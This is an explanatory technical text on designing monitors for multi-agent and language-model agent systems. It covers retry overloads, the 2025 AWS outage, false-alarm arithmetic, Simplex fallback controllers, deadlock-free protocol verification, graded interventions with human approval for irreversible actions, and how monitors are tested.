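Suppose agents send 80 new requests a second to a database that can answer 100. An agent that gets no answer within 5 seconds sends its request again, up to three times. Now the database stops for 10 seconds. For the first 5 seconds, 80 requests a second pile up. After that, the first retries double the traffic, so the queue reaches

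5 · 80 + 5 · 160 = 1,200 requests.

When the database comes back, it needs 12 seconds to work through the queued requests, oldest first. Every answer arrives after the agent has given up on that attempt, so the agents keep retrying. The retries raise traffic to as much as 320 requests a second, and the queue grows. The database now runs at full capacity without answering any request in time, although the agents' actual demand is only 80% of what it can handle.

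A retry budget limits retries to a share of new requests. With a budget of 10%, traffic in the example never exceeds 88 requests a second. The queue is 840 requests long when the database returns, and shrinks by 12 a second. After 28 seconds it is down to 500, answers arrive in time again, and the retries stop. The budget has to fit the spare capacity. If agents send 95 new requests a second, a 10% budget still allows 104.5, which is too many. The database can also discard requests whose agents have stopped waiting, which frees capacity for the rest. Random delays between retries smooth out the peaks but don't by themselves reduce the total number of requests.

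Restarting everything at once can cause a new overload. If a monitor restarts 1,000 agents together and each sends 20 requests to reload its state, the database needs 200 seconds to handle them, but the agents start retrying after 5 seconds. In a staged restart, the monitor brings the agents back in groups. A group of 20 agents adds 400 requests, which take 4 seconds while the database has nothing else to do. As more agents resume normal work, the database has less spare capacity, so the last groups have to start about 20 seconds apart. The whole restart takes about seven minutes.

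Reconnecting can also cause trouble in practice. Nasdaq blamed its three-hour trading halt of 22 August 2013 on an overload of the system that distributes prices, and traced the overload to problems reconnecting with another exchange.

US markets now reopen in stages after a market-wide halt. Since October 2020, S&P 500 futures have resumed trading five minutes before shares, so that share traders have a current price to go by. Shares then reopen through auctions, which collect orders before matching them. The MWCB Working Group found that price swings subsided quickly after the halts of March 2020, which came before the change to futures trading. *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* found larger swings immediately after reopening, but also more buying of the shares that had fallen hardest. The two findings on price swings are consistent if the larger swings were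 brief.

A timer alone is a poor basis for deciding when to restart. On 7 January 2016, trading on the Chinese stock market resumed on schedule after a 15-minute halt and stopped again about a minute later. A monitor can instead restart a small group of agents first and check whether the original failure comes back before it lets the others resume.

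## Keeping the monitor from causing failures of its own

A monitor that can pause, restart or remove agents changes the readings it uses for its next decision. If it removes a busy server, the remaining servers get busier, and some of them may then look faulty too. The monitor is part of the system's feedback, with a gain and a delay like any other agent, so it can cause the failures it is meant to detect. Route flap damping caused this kind of failure by suppressing internet routes that were only recovering.

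### How health checks prolonged the Amazon outage

On 19 and 20 October 2025, a fault at Amazon's cloud company, AWS, disrupted services in northern Virginia for more than 14 hours. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* traces the start to a database whose internet address disappeared at 11:48 p.m. Pacific time. Engineers restored the address by 2:25 a.m. The software that manages AWS's physical servers then tried to reconnect to all of them at once, which took so long that the attempts timed out and went back into the queue. This was a real case of the lasting overload described in the previous section. Engineers cleared it by 5:28 a.m., but newly launched servers then had to wait for their network settings.

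AWS's load balancers spread incoming requests over many servers. A separate health-check system regularly tests the load balancers' own machines, called nodes, and takes any that fail out of service. That morning, it set off the following chain:

1. The health-check system brought new servers into service before their network settings had arrived.
2. Some checks therefore failed, although the nodes and the servers behind them were healthy.
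3. The system removed these nodes and servers from the address directory, then restored them when the next check succeeded.
4. The alternating results increased the load on the health-check system, so its checks ran late.
5. The delays triggered automatic failover, which directs traffic away from a group of data centres that appears to have failed. This took more capacity out of service.
6. Where the remaining capacity was too small, customers' connections failed.

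AWS's monitoring detected the problem at 6:52 a.m. At 9:36 a.m., engineers disabled automatic failover, which broke the feedback loop because the monitor could no longer trigger it. This brought all the healthy nodes back and ended the connection errors. However, a real data centre failure would not have triggered failover until engineers enabled it again at 2:09 p.m.

AWS does not report how much capacity the checks removed, but removing servers can overload those that remain. For example, if ten servers each run at 70% of capacity, removing three brings the other seven to 100%, and removing a fourth overloads the rest. AWS plans to limit how much capacity a load balancer can remove when failed checks trigger failover. In the example, a limit of two servers would keep the load on the others at or below 87.5%.

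Such a limit also keeps some broken servers in use. If 30 of 100 servers are dead and the monitor may remove only 10, 20 of the remaining 90 are dead and about 22% of requests fail, which is a serious but partial outage.

### One real deadlock in 10,000 checks

Even a monitor that works as designed can do more harm than good if the failure is rare. Suppose one check in 10,000 coincides with a real deadlock. The detector catches 99% of deadlocks and raises a false alarm in 1% of healthy cases. In 10,000 checks, it raises 0.99 correct alarms on average and 9,999 · 0.01 ≈ 100 false ones. The probability that an alarm is real is

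π = 0.99 / (0.99 + 99.99) ≈ 0.0098,

or about 1%.

Which interventions may such a detector trigger without a second opinion? Let B be the benefit of intervening in a real deadlock and C the cost of intervening in a healthy case. Intervening pays on average if

π · B > (1 − π) · C,

so the benefit has to be at least 101 times the cost. Suppose an unnoticed deadlock would keep three robots idle for an hour, so that breaking it saves 180 robot-minutes. Each real deadlock comes with 101 false alarms:

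| Intervention | Cost of one false alarm (robot-minutes) | Cost of 101 false alarms | Worth triggering unaided? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start a probe search | Almost none | Almost none | Yes |
| Have one robot back up for 15 seconds | 0.25 | 25 | Yes |
| Abort a job and repeat two minutes of work | 2 | 202 | No |
| Restart all 20 robots, 5 minutes each | 100 | 10,100 | No |

The limit is about 1.8 robot-minutes per false alarm. The harm from an irreversible action, such as deleting a file, may have no upper limit, so this detector alone should never trigger one.

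A second check with the same error rates makes alarms more reliable if its errors are independent of the first check's. Out of 10,000 cases, an average of 0.98 real deadlocks and one healthy case would then fail both checks, so about half of the confirmed alarms would be real and aborting a job would be clearly worthwhile. But if the checks are only a second apart, the same late message may make both wrong. Waiting a minute before the second check is better, because late messages arrive and most healthy waits end in that time, while a deadlock persists. If three robots are really deadlocked, the delay adds three robot-minutes of idle time.

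### When a good detector still does harm

A needless interruption costs a robot some time, but it can make a language-model agent fail a task it would have completed. Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*, express the trade-off with three numbers. Let p be the share of tasks that fail without intervention, r the share of those failures that intervention rescues, and d the share of successes that it ruins. The success rate changes by

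p · r − (1 − p) · d,

which is positive only if p > d / (r + d).

In one experiment, a small language model trained to predict failure scored steps from failing runs above steps from successful ones 94% of the time. When it predicted failure with a probability above 60%, the software either undid the agent's last action or added a warning to the agent's input, at most three times per task. On questions that require combining several facts, these interventions reduced the success rate of the model MiniMax-M2.1 from 64% to between 35% and 38.5%, with warnings slightly more harmful than rollbacks. The model GLM-4.7 lost at most about four percentage points with the same interventions.

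Intervention helped in a simulated household where the model Qwen-3-8B usually failed. In a pilot study, the model failed 89% of the tasks, with r at about 12% and d at about 56%. That failure rate is above the threshold of 0.56/0.68 = 82%, so the formula predicts a gain. In the full test of 202 tasks, warnings raised the success rate from 5.8% to 8.6%.

Published accuracy figures can also overstate what a monitor detects. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that attempted two programming tasks ten times each, solving one nine times and the other once. A predictor that rates every attempt at the harder task as likely to fail, without observing any of them, ranks a failed run above a successful one 90% of the time. Among attempts at the same task it does no better than guessing,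 so it can't help decide which run to stop.

When Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues compared only runs of the same task by the same model, early monitors ranked them correctly 50–55% of the time. In their replays with a fixed computing budget, stopping runs early was worthwhile only once this figure reached roughly 84–93%. Both studies examine failures of single agents. A deadlock has a more definite signature, so a detector with reliable records of which agents are waiting for which others should do much better.

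### Switching to a simple controller and back

Engineers sometimes limit the harm by proving the fallback correct, even if they cannot verify the main controller. This approach is called runtime assurance, and its best-known form is the Simplex architecture. An advanced controller normally runs the system, and a simpler, verified baseline controller takes over if a decision module finds that the advanced controller's next action could lead to a state from which the baseline could no longer keep the system safe.

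The rule for switching back matters just as much. If the advanced controller regains control as soon as the danger has passed, it may head straight for the same danger, and control alternates rapidly between the two. Mehmood, Stoller and colleagues (2020), in *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems*, prevent this with two thresholds. Let h be a safety margin like the one in the collision rule for robots, and let λ be the most that h can fall in one time step. The baseline controller takes over when h < λ and gives up control only when

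h > m · λ, with m > 1.

If λ is 0.2 and m is 5, the baseline controller takes over when h falls below 0.2 and hands back control when h rises above 1.0. Even if h then falls as fast as it can, the next switch can't happen before the fifth step.

In a simulated flock of 15 robots, ordinary flocking rules repeatedly brought robots closer than the permitted distance. With a Simplex module on each robot, none came too close, and the baseline controllers were active only 2.47% of the time. The comparison used one run with the modules and one without, but Mehmood and colleagues also prove that the group stays safe if every robot uses the scheme and starts in a state from which the baseline controller can keep it safe.

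A wider margin makes the baseline and advanced controllers alternate less often but does not rule it out. In a simulated power grid, the baseline controller took over as the voltage neared its upper limit and lowered the voltage, which returned control to the advanced controller. The voltage stayed within its limits but changed abruptly each time control switched. The guarantee also covers only safety, not progress.

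With several fallback controllers, the monitor could also alternate between those. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, rank them by their longest recovery time and allow a switch only to a faster one. With M fallback controllers, a recovery can therefore include at most M − 1 such switches. The main controller regains control when

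V ≤ α · c,

where V measures how far the robot has strayed in position and heading, c is the edge of the region in which the fallback controller is provably stable, and α is a number between 0 and 1.

Jäger and colleagues used the method on a delivery robot that must stay within a metre of its path, and report that it maintained safety when they injected faults. Each decision took 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 at most. The proof assumes a simplified model of the robot's motion, so they used a more realistic simulation to find out how far ahead the monitor has to predict.

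### A supervisor that never blocks the system

Supervisory control theory, which Ramadge and Wonham founded in the 1980s, addresses progress directly. Its method computes a supervisor from a model of the agents and a list of the events that the supervisor can prevent. It can stop a robot from entering a lift, for example, but not a motor from failing. The computation goes as follows:

1. Combine the agents' models into one map of all joint states and the events that lead from one to another.
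2. Delete every forbidden state, such as a collision.
3. Delete every state from which an unpreventable event leads to a deleted state.
4. Delete every state from which no path leads to completion.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until nothing more has to go.

While the system runs, the supervisor prevents every event that would lead to a deleted state, and it forbids no more than necessary. If the starting state was deleted, no suitable supervisor exists.

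Suppose Ada takes the lift and then needs the loading bay, while Ben takes the bay and then needs the lift. Once Ada has the lift and Ben has the bay, no path leads to completion, so step 4 deletes that state. If the supervisor can stop either robot, it lets whichever comes first take both resources and holds back the other. Now suppose a person drives Ben's trolley and the supervisor cannot keep the driver out of the bay. Step 3 then also deletes the state in which Ada has the lift and the bay is still free, because the driver could enter at any moment. So Ada has to wait until the driver has finished.

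Dimmunix can avoid a deadlock pattern only after it has occurred, whereas this supervisor prevents it from the start. But like any proof, its guarantee applies only to the model. "Never blocks" also means only that the agents can always still reach completion, so they may cycle forever without finishing.

### Repairing the protocol before the agents start

Language-model agents come without a model of their behaviour, so *TraceFix* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to write one from a description of the task. The language model lists the agents, the locks on shared resources, and the permitted messages between agents, then writes each agent's coordination steps as a small program.

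A conventional program called a model checker explores every order in which these steps can occur, within set limits such as three waiting messages per channel. If it finds a deadlock, it outputs the sequence of steps that led there, which the language model uses to repair the protocol. This repeats until the checker finds no more errors.

All 48 test tasks passed, 30 at the first attempt and the rest after at most four repairs. Deadlocks caused 20 of the 29 repair attempts. A typical deadlock arose when a coordinating agent finished after the expected number of messages, but another agent had to retry and sent one more. Tasks that involved only locks, including the dining philosophers, all passed at the first attempt.

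The agents then receive their verified steps as part of their instructions. At runtime, a monitor rejects every lock or message operation that the protocol does not declare. Xia and colleagues compared this with three alternatives, using GPT-5 mini in 432 runs each:

| How the agents coordinated | Average completion | Runs with all objectives met | Deadlock or livelock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verified steps, undeclared operations rejected | 89.4% | 81.5% | 8.8% |
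| Steps in the instructions, declarations not enforced | 86.2% | 69.7% | 21.1% |
| A mediator performs all lock and message operations | 78.4% | 44.7% | 4.5% |
| A shared chat only | 75.0% | 29.3% | 32.6% |

The mediator caused the fewest deadlocks of the four methods but often left work unfinished, because it could not adapt when a tool failed unexpectedly. A team that judged the methods by deadlocks alone would choose the mediator, even though the agents met all their objectives in fewer than half of its runs.

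Xia and colleagues ran 15 tasks with verified and unverified protocols under the same monitor to measure the value of the repairs themselves. Verification reduced deadlock and livelock from 31.1% to 14.1% of runs.

The monitor checks whether an operation is allowed at all, but not whether it comes at the right time. If the protocol requires two agents to lock file A before file B, one can still lock B first. The monitor accepts this because both locks are declared, and the agents can end up waiting for each other. Xia and colleagues attribute the remaining deadlocks to such step-order errors and suggest tracking each agent's position in its program.

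The verification also does not check for livelock or starvation, because some valid protocols contain loops with no fixed end, such as a reviewer who may keep rejecting a draft. When the checker ran out of time, some repairs simplified the protocol so much that it lost coordination the task needed.

### Deriving every agent's program from one workflow

*Provable Coordination for LLM Agents via Message Sequence Charts* (Bollig, Függer and Nowak, 2026) presents a method that rules out deadlock by construction instead of searching for it. A message sequence chart is a diagram with a vertical line for each participant and an arrow for each message. Developers write one workflow for the whole group of agents in a text version of this notation, and a tool called ZipperGen derives each agent's program from it. Every message in the workflow becomes a "send" for one agent and a matching "receive"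 for another.

Decisions are the difficult part. In one example, a planner may send its plan to a reviewer before an executor carries it out, and an orchestrator combines the results. The executor may finish before the reviewer has started, so the orchestrator cannot determine whether to wait for a review unless it has been told whether there will be one. The workflow names one agent as the owner of each decision, and ZipperGen adds messages that send the decision to the other agents involved.

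Bollig and colleagues prove that every partial run of the derived programs can be extended to a complete one, a guarantee similar to the computed supervisor's. The proof assistant Lean has checked their proof. The proof assumes that loops end, and it does not cover a language model call that never returns or what happens inside the agents' actions. Two agents that lock the same files outside the workflow could therefore presumably still block each other.

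The guarantee also does not ensure that the work is correct. When Bollig and colleagues had GPT-4.1 write workflows for an arithmetic task, ZipperGen accepted all ten on the first attempt, but only six gave the correct answer. GPT-4o mini produced no acceptable workflow in up to eight attempts per run.

### A graded sequence of interventions

For systems without such guarantees, the false-alarm arithmetic suggests an order of escalation. The limits below are starting points that engineers would have to adjust:

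| Step | Examples | Who may trigger it | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look again | Take a new snapshot, start a probe search | The monitor, after any alarm | A share of network traffic |
| Make room | Have a robot back up, delay new jobs | The monitor, after any alarm | Once per agent in five minutes, ends automatically |
| Undo recent work | Roll back or abort one agent | The monitor, after a delayed second check | Three times per job |
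| Stop a group | Pause in a safe state, restart in stages | The monitor, if undoing has failed, with notice to a person | 20% of capacity at a time |
| Act irreversibly | Delete data, cancel a shipment | A person | Separate approval each time |

A warning to a human operator belongs near the top of the table. Given what happened to MiniMax, a warning inserted into a language-model agent's input should be grouped with the rollbacks until tests show that the agent tolerates it.

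Wei (2026), in *From Agent Loops to Structured Graphs*, proposes a similar order for language-model agents. To prevent endless replanning, the system first retries a failed step, then changes part of the plan, and may write a new plan only when both have failed. Wei reports no experiments on the design, so its benefit is unproven. A strict order can also be too slow, so a monitor that predicts a collision should go straight to the safe state.

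Whether an action is reversible depends on the circumstances. During the Amazon outage, failed health checks led automation to shut down servers used by Lambda, a service that runs customers' programs. Replacing them normally takes minutes, but launches of new servers were still failing. A monitor should therefore confirm that a replacement is available before it removes anything. It should also stop repeating an intervention that isn't working, and call a person when it reaches a limit. It should combine alarms with a common cause into a single request to that person, to avoid a backlog like Waymo's.

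Two monitors can also work against each other. The Amazon outage began this way. Three copies of a program independently applied plans for the database's addresses. One copy confirmed that its plan was newer than the current one, then ran into long delays. Meanwhile, another copy applied a much newer plan and started deleting old ones. The slow copy, relying on its now-outdated check, then overwrote the new plan with its old one, and the clean-up deleted that plan, leaving no addresses. Numbered grants, described earlier for file locks, would have prevented the overwrite if the address directory had rejected any plan whose number was outdated at the time of the write.

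Two monitors can send conflicting commands to the same agent. If a deadlock monitor orders a robot to reverse while a collision monitor orders it to stop, the collision monitor's command should take priority and the deadlock monitor should select another robot. Testing every combination of interventions soon becomes impractical. *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) notes that n Simplex modules allow 2ⁿ combinations of advanced and baseline controllers, or 1,024 for ten modules. A simple rule is to let only one monitor at a time change a given agent, with a fixed ranking that puts safety before progress.

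Finally, the system needs a defined response for when the monitor fails, whether it stops responding or returns bad data. AWS had designed its customer support site to bypass an account-checking system if that system's responses were unsuccessful. During the outage, the account-checking system returned invalid data, so the site did not bypass it and locked out legitimate customers. If a monitor suddenly reports half of all agents as faulty, the system should treat the monitor as probably faulty and suspend its power to intervene.

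When the monitor is unavailable, agents can usually continue reversible work under fixed step and time limits, but they should stop before doing anything irreversible. If an agent can resume safely, any pause the monitor orders should expire on its own, because otherwise a crashed monitor could leave the agent waiting forever.

### Testing by observation and by injected faults

A new monitor can first run on the real system without the power to intervene. It records what it would have done, and engineers compare this with what actually happened. This measures false alarms at almost no risk, but it takes many observations. If a detector raises no false alarms in n independent checks of a healthy system, its false-alarm rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is below one in 10,000 therefore takes about 30,000 such checks. Repeated checks during the same long wait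 are not independent, so a thousand of them provide little more evidence than one.

Observation alone produces too few real deadlocks to measure how many the monitor misses. Engineers can create deadlocks in a simulation or a closed-off area, for example by having each robot hold a resource that the next one needs, in a closed loop. If the monitor detects all of 59 independent test deadlocks, its detection rate for deadlocks of that kind is above 95% with 95% confidence. The tests should also include harmless conditions that resemble deadlock, such as slow agents and late messages, and faults in the monitor itself.

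Injecting faults can reveal differences that are hard to see in normal operation. In TraceFix, verified protocols had a larger advantage over unverified ones when Xia and colleagues injected one or two faults than when nothing went wrong. Recovery needs such tests too. AWS had no established procedure for recovering from the overload in its server-management software, and is now building tests of the software's recovery.

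Neither method shows how the system responds to real interventions. For example, a health-check system that only kept records would have logged the alternating results at Amazon without removing any capacity. Vasudev and colleagues therefore recommend running a pilot of 50 tasks, both with and without intervention, to estimate p, r and d before deployment. Fifty tasks give only a rough estimate, since at a failure rate of 89% only five or six succeed without intervention, and d is estimated from those.

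Once the monitor can intervene, its false alarms become harder to count. If it aborts a healthy job and the job then finishes on the second attempt, the log looks the same as it would for a deadlock that the monitor resolved. Where waiting does no harm, engineers can have the monitor wait a few minutes before acting on a small random share of its alarms. The share of those cases that resolve without help estimates how often the monitor intervenes unnecessarily.
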